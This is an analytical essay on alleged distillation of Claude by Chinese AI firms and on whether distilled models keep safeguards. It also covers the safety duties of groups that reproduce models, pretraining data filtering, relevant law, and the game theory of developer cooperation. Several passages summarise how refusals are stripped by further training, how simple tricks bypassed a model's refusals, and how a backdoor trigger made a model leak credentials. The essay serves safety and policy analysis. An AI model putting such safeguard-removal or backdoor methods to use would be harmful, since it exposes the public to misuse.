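On 8 September three American security agencies issued a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says it listed the American models each firm had targeted and how the firms had disguised their requests. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the agencies described millions of requests spread across different accounts and platforms. The agencies' support makes the earlier allegations by Anthropic and the White House somewhat more credible, although the US government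 has its own interest in slowing Chinese AI.

Later that week, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the number of Chinese developers caught since February to seven and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Most of the campaigns targeted Anthropic's Opus models. One involved a more advanced model, and Fable is the only remaining candidate because Anthropic said it had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. This is consistent with the White House's claim but does little to confirm it.

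Anthropic newly alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* puts one instance at nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic believes Moonshot then trained on the answers. Moonshot declined to comment. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation.

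If the allegation is true, Moonshot also wronged its customers. Anthropic says that conversations relayed by Moonshot, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, many of them using services popular in America and Europe. These people didn't know that their messages were also going to another company. That would be wrong even if Moonshot had a licence from Anthropic and K3 had good safeguards.

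By late November, sources told Reuters that better defences against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model and slowed Moonshot. If so, both companies were probably relying on distillation to some extent. But the sources were anonymous, and new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect in the same month. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (3 December 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the defences to hurt the refinement of existing models first, and the chip limits to hurt the long training runs that produce new ones.

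People at Moonshot probably used Claude on a large scale through accounts they weren't entitled to, and it's fairly likely that K3 learned something from Claude's answers. Nobody has shown that most of K3's ability came from them. Both companies have money at stake, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to Bloomberg, so is Moonshot. The case that Anthropic was wronged doesn't depend on how much K3 gained from the answers, because opening thousands of accounts under false names is deceptive either way.

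### Whether a distilled model loses the original's safeguards

Anthropic wrote in February that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". Safeguards that are part of the service, such as filters and account bans, don't transfer, but a distilled model might still learn some of Claude's refusals.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports a small test of copying a model through its answers. The researchers trained a general model, LLaMA-3 8B, on the answers of a medical model, Meditron-7B. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to Meditron-7B, the original LLaMA-3 8B and the version trained on Meditron-7B's answers, and an automatic judge assessed the replies.

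| Model | Failed to refuse | Gave an unsafe answer, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (the teacher) | 14% | 66% |
| LLaMA-3 8B before distillation | 78% | 46% |
| LLaMA-3 8B after distillation | 94% | 86% |

The student ended up less safe than both its teacher, Meditron, and its own starting point. The exact figures are not very reliable, though, because fifty requests is a small sample and the judge, oddly, classed two thirds of the teacher's answers as unsafe even though the teacher refused so often. Meditron was also not a well-protected teacher.

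Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on entirely harmless tasks made students from several model families more willing to help with harmful requests. These students already had safety training, and learning to follow instructions better partly undid it. The researchers trained only a small add-on to each model, so full training could do more or less damage. *DART* (2026) found that a student learned its teacher's reasoning about demographic groups but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers inoffensive. Extra training to find and repair the harmful answers produced a model that was more accurate and less toxic than the baseline.

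Some results are more encouraging. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that under one kind of attack, distilled models leaked private information about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for ordinary instruction-trained models. But the distilled models also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, which the ordinary models almost never did. In *SafeSteer* (2026), which aimed to pass on refusals, the student model learned safe behaviour from a teacher that refused nearly everything, without also learning to refuse harmless requests.

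So a student model can inherit refusals if the people training it want it to, but they shouldn't expect this to happen by accident. The companies Anthropic accuses were allegedly collecting answers about coding, reasoning and using software tools, and requests on those topics produce few refusals to imitate. That makes Anthropic's February wording about right for refusals and its September wording too strong. No published experiment has measured what a model the size of K3 keeps from a teacher like Claude.

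The accused companies also do their own safety training. GLM-5.3 refused every harmful request that Anthropic made directly, but simple tricks got past the refusals. Outsiders can't tell whether this behaviour came entirely from Z.ai's own safety training or partly from Claude.

Developers can also use a teacher model to instill limits unrelated to preventing harm. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. The US government's concerns are also partly political. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios warned in April that distillation can strip away the guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A model could lose those guardrails and still refuse to help build a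 weapon.

It makes no difference to the public whether a model lost its refusals during copying or never had them, so a team that trained its own hacking model and a team that copied one both have to add safeguards and test them. But distillation may make it harder to tell how much testing a model needs. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with biological or hacking work even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Still, a team that set out to copy only coding skills would be unwise to assume that its model learned nothing else.

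### The charge of hypocrisy

Many people find it hard to sympathise with the accusers, who trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's February complaint beside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. Newspapers and authors are also suing OpenAI. The argument is that if a company may learn from a novelist without permission, then Moonshot may learn from Claude, and if it may not, Anthropic did the same wrong first and cannot fairly complain.

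The facts behind the charge are largely right. What follows from them is narrower than many critics suppose.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed this kind of reply in *Casting the First Stone* (2006). He argued that people can lose the standing to condemn an act if they have done something similar, but that doesn't make the act right. A burglar who complains that another burglar robbed him may not be taken seriously, but the second burglar still has to return what he took. Other people can also make the complaint. Anthropic says some of the fake accounts used stolen credit cards and other companies' access keys, and those victims had not trained models on anyone's novels.

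The charge does more to weaken the principle that training on someone's work without permission is theft. Anthropic can't rely on that principle against Moonshot while rejecting it in its own case. Like OpenAI, it also forbids customers to use its models' answers to build competing models, so it asks others to follow a rule that it doesn't follow when it trains on their writing. The best reply is that authors published their work, whereas Claude's users accept terms before they see any answers. This reply is less convincing because Anthropic didn't buy all the books it used.

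Anthropic can still object to the deception. In June 2025 an American judge, William Alsup, drew a similar line in the authors' case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He ruled that training a model on books was fair use, a permitted exception to copyright, but that this did not excuse building a library from pirated copies. By the same approach, it may be acceptable for Moonshot to learn from Claude's answers, but not to get them through thousands of false accounts. Some of the experts who defended Moonshot in July were really defending only the learning.

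Hypocrisy has no bearing on the danger to the public. If K3 helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the fact that Anthropic once downloaded pirated novels does not reduce the harm to the hospital. Distilling Claude doesn't compensate the novelists either. A student model may learn from Claude what Claude learned from their books, and two companies then profit from their work instead of one.

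### Users of a leaked model

Most people who use a stolen or leaked model had no part in the theft or leak. The best-known example is LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced it in February 2023 and gave the weights to approved researchers under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta kept approving researchers and asked some websites to remove copies, but it couldn't recall the files.

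People then used LLaMA in different ways. Some passed around the original files. Georgi Gerganov wrote software that could run the model on an ordinary laptop but did not include the weights. A group at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model and called the result Alpaca. This was also distillation, and it cost under $600. The group barred commercial use, citing Meta's licence and OpenAI's terms. It published its data and code but not the weights, and soon took down the public demonstration, partly because the filters were inadequate.

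The leaker broke an agreement with Meta, or helped someone who had, but a stranger who downloaded the files a month later had made no such agreement. Laws against receiving stolen goods fit the stranger's case poorly, because they partly protect an owner who wants the goods back, and Meta still had its weights. *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) is a closer comparison. The US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call. He had played no part in the recording, and the call concerned a matter of public importance. Model weights are rarely newsworthy in that way, but the decision supports the idea that a later user isn't automatically responsible for the original wrong.

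Later users share the leaker's wrong if they encouraged it, for example by offering money or promising to host the files. They can also commit a wrong of their own against the public by spreading the model further, and this is most serious early on. Say that a developer has an 80% chance of recovering each copy of a dangerous model. It will recover all of them

- about half the time if there are three copies (0.8³ ≈ 0.51)
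- about one time in nine if there are ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11)

Making the fourth copy of a leaked model may destroy a real chance of containing it, whereas making the ten-thousandth changes almost nothing. Researchers who study a leaked model on their own machines, without passing it on, do far less harm than people who make either copy, and they may find faults that others need to know about. The remaining objection is that widespread use of a leaked model encourages further leaks, because leakers can expect an eager audience.

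Meta largely gave up its own ground for complaint in July 2023, when it published LLaMA's successor for commercial use. The public's interest in safety didn't depend on that decision. Even in March, people who used the leaked LLaMA bore little blame for endangering the public, because the model was too weak to be very dangerous. People who used a leaked copy of a model like Claude Mythos Preview would bear serious blame, whatever Anthropic later decided to sell.

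The same reasoning applies to people who use Kimi K3. A hospital that runs the published weights has not deceived Anthropic, even if every accusation against Moonshot is true. Its use would then slightly encourage Moonshot to do the same again, which is a weak reason for one hospital to avoid K3 and a stronger one for a cloud company that offers it to thousands of customers. The cloud company also decides whether to provide filters and monitoring with the model, and if it provides neither, it is responsible for that choice regardless of how Moonshot made K3.

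## The safety work a reproducing group owes

Any group that builds, copies or modifies a model is responsible for leaving out the original developer's precautions, just as a cloud company is when it offers Kimi K3 without filters. One simple principle is that anyone who discards someone else's precautions takes on the duty they served. If Anthropic screens requests to stop criminals from breaking into hospital networks, a group that offers the same ability without the screening has to protect the hospitals some other way.

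### Where the duty comes from

Under this principle, the group has to replace only the precautions that protect other people. It doesn't need a substitute for restrictions that mainly protect the developer, such as Anthropic's ban on using Claude's answers to build competing models.

The principle fails, though, for a team that trains its own model from scratch. That team has discarded no safeguards, yet its model can do as much damage as a copy. The principle also fails when the original developer was careless. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop British and American testers from getting it to attack simulated networks, so under the principle, a group that modified K3 would have almost no duty to protect people from hacking. But the group's duty to the people it endangers can't depend on how careful Moonshot was.

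A reproducing group's duty to do safety work arguably comes from making a dangerous ability available. The original developer's precautions show which harms a well-informed organisation thought worth preventing. For each precaution it leaves out, the group should be able to explain what now prevents the harm, or why nothing needs to. For example, a team that publishes a GPT-4-class model in December 2026 can point out that stronger models are already public.

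### How much protection is enough

The strictest reading of the duty would require a reproducing group to take the same safety measures as the original developer. A group that publishes weights can't do this, because it can't monitor people who run the model on their own machines. The duty would therefore forbid even harmless releases of weights. It would also let a large company raise its competitors' costs by adding precautions that do little good.

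Requiring equal protection by other means is more reasonable, and a group that hosts its model can often provide it. Its safeguards don't have to be perfect, since skilled attackers often get past those of closed models too. The standard is much harder to meet for published weights, because users can remove the model's refusals and nothing in the weights can replace a provider who notices an attack and closes the account. A group that publishes weights can offer roughly equal protection only if the model lacks the dangerous ability and would still lack it after a determined person tried to add it.

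The group might instead owe only reasonable care, meaning the precautions whose burden is small compared with the harm they would prevent. People tend to judge reasonable care by what others in the business do, which would be a low standard here. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing, before release, how dangerous hostile retraining could make it. Courts don't always accept common practice as a defence. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American court found the owners of two tugs at fault for not providing working radios, although most other tug owners didn't provide them either.

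Reasonable care is the right standard for spam and ordinary fraud. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, the possible loss is so large that almost any effective precaution is worth taking. Reasonable care then requires about as much as equal protection does, and a group that can't provide that level of care should not publish.

#### Whether a lack of money is an excuse

Being unable to afford safety work may not excuse a small group from doing it. England's Court of Appeal rejected a similar excuse in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), when it held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one because the people she might hit needed the same protection from her as from anyone else.

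Judges have made allowances for people with few resources when those people didn't create the danger. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), lightning set fire to a tree on an Australian landowner's property. The court said his duty to his neighbours depended partly on his means, because the fire had started through no fault of his. He still lost, because he could have put it out at little expense but let it burn. A team that builds a powerful model has chosen to create the danger, so it has a much weaker claim to such an allowance. It can also meet its duty at no expense by keeping the weights private.

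The better argument for leniency is that if safety work is expensive, only large companies will be able to publish models, and control of AI will become more concentrated. This is a real drawback and a good reason for governments and foundations to pay for tests that small groups can't afford, but it doesn't justify making the public bear the risk of an untested model. The expense matters mainly for models near the frontier, because a group with a weak model can meet its duty with a few inexpensive tests.

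### Estimating the worst that a misuser could do

Testing the version a group plans to release can badly understate the danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused to answer, but a version without refusals scored higher than human experts.

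The researchers imagined a misuser with strong technical skills, suitable data and a computing budget of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. This person couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train the finished one further. The researchers then did this further training themselves, making private versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused. They trained one to do as well as possible at biology with the use of a web browser, and another to do as well as possible at hacking.

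They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and, for biology, with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally slightly better than the other open-weight models, but much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these, and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with web browsing.

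The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with security.

OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the altered versions stayed below the High level.

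SecureBio's involvement matters because OpenAI wanted to publish the model and was judging it by its own threshold. Some of the study's weaknesses make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. For instance, the researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably understated what people could already do without gpt-oss. But a real misuser might get further than the researchers did, because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not try to restore the biology material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

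Wallace and colleagues also warn developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal risk, since many small increases in risk can add up.

Most small groups couldn't spend millions of dollars on a study like OpenAI's, but they may not need to. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. A small team can learn much of what OpenAI learned by testing a version that doesn't refuse and has ordinary tools. The team should treat the score as a minimum, because a misuser with more money could get a higher one, and allow a wider safety margin than OpenAI did. It also has to keep the test version secure, because misusers would want to steal a model without safeguards.

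### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

People can quickly train a model out of its refusals because it still contains the withheld knowledge. Filtering the training data is meant to keep that knowledge out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this method.

The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. A program searched every document for terms linked to dangerous biology, and about 92% passed. In the strictest version, they dropped the rest. In a milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

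On questions about dangerous biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare a list of possible answers, yet they showed no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after training.

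EleutherAI, which benefits if people think open models can be made safe, carried out the study with AISI. It released the models and code, so other researchers can check the results.

Filtering offers limited protection, because a filtered model could still answer a question about dangerous biology if given a scientific paper containing the answer. Someone misusing the model could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge with a search engine. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood both extra training and access to the papers. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for attitudes such as a willingness to be abusive. The study measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless related topics, and its models were weak even for their size.

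The filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction.

#### Follow-up studies in 2026

Later research has made filtering look more effective at keeping a model ignorant, but has raised doubts about how long the ignorance lasts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens about it instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. In their largest models, it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

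Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models of up to 3 billion parameters that learn patterns in proteins rather than in text. They removed viral proteins from the training data. The filtered models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins, with almost no loss on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. But restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Most of the damage was to performance on one family, the retroviruses, so a good average result can hide large gaps in protection.

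Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that someone who already had suitable text to train on could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had accepted that their 300 million tokens was not much, but they expected getting suitable text to be the main obstacle. Their own collection of fairly harmless documents and questions had cost more than $200,000 to make. This argument is convincing for knowledge that only a few experts have, but much less so for anything in published papers.

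*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), the most promising follow-up, combines filtering with a kind of negative training. Throughout the main training, the researchers periodically used some of the removed medical documents to train the model to predict medical text poorly. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to be trained on to match a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Protection (model with about 1 billion parameters) | Medical text needed to restore the model |
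|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then a standard method for removing knowledge after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering with negative training | 2.09 million tokens |

Negative training made the knowledge about twenty times harder to restore than filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with the size of the model. The barrier is still tiny, since by a rough calculation one high-end chip can train a model of that size on 2 million tokens in less than a minute. On the medical exams, though, the negatively trained model still did worse than the filtered one after considerably more training than that. Glarou and Jaggi tested no model larger than 1 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the advantage keeps growing up to the size of Kimi K3.

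Judging by the figure for filtering individual tokens, a method that greatly slows a model's learning during its main training may only double the amount of text someone needs to teach it the subject later. A group should therefore measure how easily people could restore the knowledge, as well as how much the model knows at release.

Filtering the training data is worth the small burden it puts on a group that trains a model from scratch, because people who lack the skill or data to retrain the model can't restore what was removed. It doesn't justify publishing a model that would be catastrophic in the hands of someone who has both. It also doesn't help a group that modifies an existing model, because that model has already learned whatever its developer left in the data.

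### Outside review, staged release and hosting

Groups tend to overrate their own models, so they should have outsiders check their test results before deciding whether to release the weights. They should also say in advance which results would make them keep the weights private. Moonshot, by contrast, promised a release date for Kimi K3 before the British and American assessment came out.

Staged release can include a step between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues discuss an arrangement in which users run most of the model on their own machines but the developer keeps part of it on a server. The developer could then still cut off anyone who misused the model. But the constant traffic between the user's machine and the server slows the model, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part.

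A group that modifies somebody else's model should also check that its copy is authentic. Help Net Security reports that the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in an Alibaba model. A secret trigger made the model leak the user's project credentials. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend digital signatures, which let people confirm that a file is the one its developer published. The group should sign its own files too, and tell users which of the original safeguards are missing.

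| Measure | What it costs | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing without filters or refusals | Some weeks of work and secure storage for the test version | Kinds of misuse that nobody thought to test |
| Training the model to be as dangerous as possible | Up to several million dollars, and expert data | Better methods that people invent after release |
| Filtering the training data | Little computing power, but perhaps a whole new training run if the filter fails | Later retraining, or use of dangerous papers that a user supplies |
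| Outside review | A delay, and trust in the reviewers | Mistakes that the reviewers share with the group |
| Staged release | Time, and users who go elsewhere | Misuse that begins after the last stage |
| Hosting instead of publishing | Chips and staff for the group; privacy for its users | Requests that get past the filters; theft of the weights |
| Signing the files | Almost nothing | Misuse of the genuine model |

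### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models placed on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't cover research and development before that point. A team can therefore build and test a model privately without having to follow the Act's rules, but the rules may apply once the team publishes the weights. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

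The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic duties. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt only from the documentation and information duties.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a provider loses the exemption by making money from the model, for example by charging for commercial use. Kimi K3's custom licence includes terms about revenue, so it might not qualify. The MIT licence for GLM-5.3 has no such terms.

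No model with "systemic risk" gets the exemption. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that this class covers models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and that the Act presumes a model belongs to it if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must notify the Commission when a model reaches this threshold, and the Commission can also add other models to the class. SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) lists further duties, including testing the model against attack and reducing the risks it could cause across the EU. Providers also have to report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though that protection achieves little once they have released the weights.

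The Act doesn't forbid them to publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues note that the code recognises how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. It encourages their developers to focus on safeguards, documentation and warnings beforehand.

A distilled model may take far fewer than 10²⁵ calculations to train and still be very capable. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that some models below the state of the art can pose systemic risks, for example because many people use them. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* explains that the Commission can consider the number of users, the model's autonomy and its access to tools when deciding whether to classify a model as posing systemic risk. The law can therefore cover a distilled model trained with little computation, but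 the Commission has to act first, and by then the weights may have been public for months.

#### The rule for modified models

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that if the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ calculations. Anyone who exceeds the limit when modifying such a model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

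This limit is far too high to catch most people who weaken a model's safeguards. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

The limit is about 600 times higher. A third of 10²⁵ calculations costs roughly $11 million at the prices Maiwald and colleagues use. The misuser OpenAI imagined could spend an entire budget making a model of that size more dangerous and still not become its provider. The Commission has some room to act, because the rule is meant to cover significant changes in a model's abilities or risks, and the one-third figure is only an indicator of such a change.

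#### American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning they do themselves. These developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

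At the prices used earlier, 10²⁶ calculations cost about $330 million, so the law covers almost no small groups. It also does not cover a distilled model if the student's own training stays below that limit, or a group that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because the group has not used that much computing power itself.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 expressly covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments then brought the law closer to California's and tied its main duties to revenue above $500 million, so those duties would not apply to a small group, however it made its model. Illinois also has a frontier-model law, and a group releasing a model there would need to check its thresholds separately.

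Whether these laws apply depends mostly on computing power and revenue, which are easy to measure but are poor indicators of how dangerous a small group's model is. A group the laws don't cover may still be sued for negligence, though the victim would first have to find out which model the attacker used.

### A ten-person team with a near-frontier model

Suppose ten people have further trained a large open-weight model, partly on a closed model's answers. They spent $3 million on computing and have $600,000 left. Their model seems slightly better at hacking than GLM-5.3, and they want to publish the weights.

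The group probably has few duties under the frontier laws. Three million dollars of computing is well below the European limit for modifiers if the original model took 10²⁵ calculations to train, and it is far below the Californian limit. The group's duties to the public depend on what the model can do.

A group reproducing a model can't filter the original training data, so it should begin by testing a version that doesn't refuse requests. The tests should cover hacking and biology, and the model should have a web browser and coding tools. The group should compare it with the best open-weight models, and also set an absolute limit beforehand that doesn't change when a competitor releases a model. It should then ask an outside body to check the results.

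Suppose the model builds a complete attack on 20% of the browser flaws in ExploitBench, compared with 12% for GLM-5.3, and does no better in biology than existing open models. Publishing it would give attackers a noticeably better tool, and the team's refusal training would not stop them for long. The team should keep the weights private for now.

The team could still let people use the model. The chips for a model the size of DeepSeek v3 cost about $256,000 in early 2025, which the team can afford. Monitoring is harder to pay for, because covering all 168 hours of a week takes more than four full-time staff. Instead of running a public service around the clock, the team could serve a few dozen vetted security firms and switch the model off when nobody is on duty, or license it to a larger host that already has filters and monitors.

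The team should also decide what would lead it to publish the weights later. It might publish once software makers have had time to repair the flaws the model can exploit, or once the weights of an equally capable model are public. To give researchers something sooner, it could train and publish a smaller version, provided that version passes the same tests.

The team would owe much less if its model turned out to be less capable than GLM-5.3 at every dangerous task, and no cheaper or easier to run. It could then sign the files, describe the missing safeguards and publish.

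The hardest case is when the hacking results are reassuring but the team has no biologist, can't pay for a proper biology test, and can't find an institute willing to run one. Having no evidence of biological danger doesn't justify publishing the model when the team hasn't looked for any, and the original developer's biology filters suggest that someone better informed was worried. The team should keep hosting the model, blocking the requests those filters covered, until someone can test it.

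## What counts as defection among AI developers

In this debate, defection means breaking a cooperative norm for one's own advantage while others keep it. Suppose the ten-person team keeps its weights private, and a month later another small group publishes an equally dangerous model and picks up the customers the team turned away. The team would probably call the other group a defector. To justify the accusation, the team has to show that such a norm existed, that it applied to the other group, and that other developers were mostly keeping it.

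Game theorists use "defecting" more loosely, to mean making the selfish move in certain games, even if the players have never spoken to each other. People arguing about AI often slip from this sense into the moral one and accuse a company of betraying its rivals when it has only done something they disliked.

### Broken promises and promises nobody made

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and said that OpenAI would take in evaluators on the same terms, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right."

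OpenAI will break its word if it later denies its evaluators access. Musk's three words did not commit xAI to anything, so xAI could turn evaluators away without breaking a promise made that day. Later that month, however, xAI signed the voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies. Moonshot took no part in the earlier exchange.

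A company can also keep only part of a promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi calls the evaluator commitments excellent but writes that the companies are giving less than the full access they promised because they have intellectual property to protect. If he is right, that is a breach, though a much smaller one than giving evaluators no access.

Changing a promise is harder to classify. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a case from May 2025. Anthropic grades its precautions by "AI Safety Levels", and in 2023 it promised to define level 4 by the time it built a model that needed level 3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3, it had published broad thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had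 changed the rule in October 2024. Its main list of policy changes omitted this one, but a marked-up document linked from the same page included it.

Anthropic revised the promise before it fell due, which is better than ignoring it. But other people may have relied on the old version, such as employees who joined because of it or rivals who adopted similar policies in return. To change a promise fairly, a company should tell those people plainly and early enough for them to respond. If it can rewrite the promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, and few people notice, the promise does little to constrain it.

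### Two games that need different remedies

Two laboratories, A and B, have each built a dangerous model and must decide separately whether to hold it back or release it. Each number below is what a laboratory gets overall, counting its profits and the harm it suffers or cares about. A's result comes first.

| Releasing alone pays 4 | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
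| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. A always gets one more by releasing, and the same is true for B, so both release and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because A does better by releasing even if it is certain that B will hold back.

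Now suppose that releasing alone pays only 2, perhaps because customers dislike reckless companies or because the harm would hit the releasing laboratory too.

| Releasing alone pays 2 | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A releases** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best choice now depends on p, the probability that B holds back:

- holding back: 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
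- releasing: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is at least as good as releasing when 3p ≥ 1 + p, that is, when the probability p that the other laboratory holds back is at least 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Neither laboratory wants to release if the other holds back, but each may release out of fear that the other will. "Defector" is a poor description of a laboratory that does this, because it ends up with less than it would have had if both had held back.

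*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, both then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, lists five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Four correspond to numbers in the tables: a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse result when everyone cheats. The fifth is trust, which is represented by p.

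The list is useful because it suggests things to change. Suppose that governments bought more from careful companies, which raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5. In the stag hunt, A would then hold back if

3p + 0.5 × (1 − p) ≥ 1 + p

which is true when p is at least one third. A would need much less faith in B. The same subsidy would change nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where releasing would still pay more whatever B did.

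Treating two laboratories as equals is a simplification. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In the preprint, one side leads the race. In one of its four scenarios, both sides would prefer to pause but fear being exploited, much as in the stag hunt. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The columnist thinks Amodei assumes this scenario, since he wants to slow American companies while using export controls to hold China back. According to the column, the preprint finds that greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but cutting its supply of chips does not.

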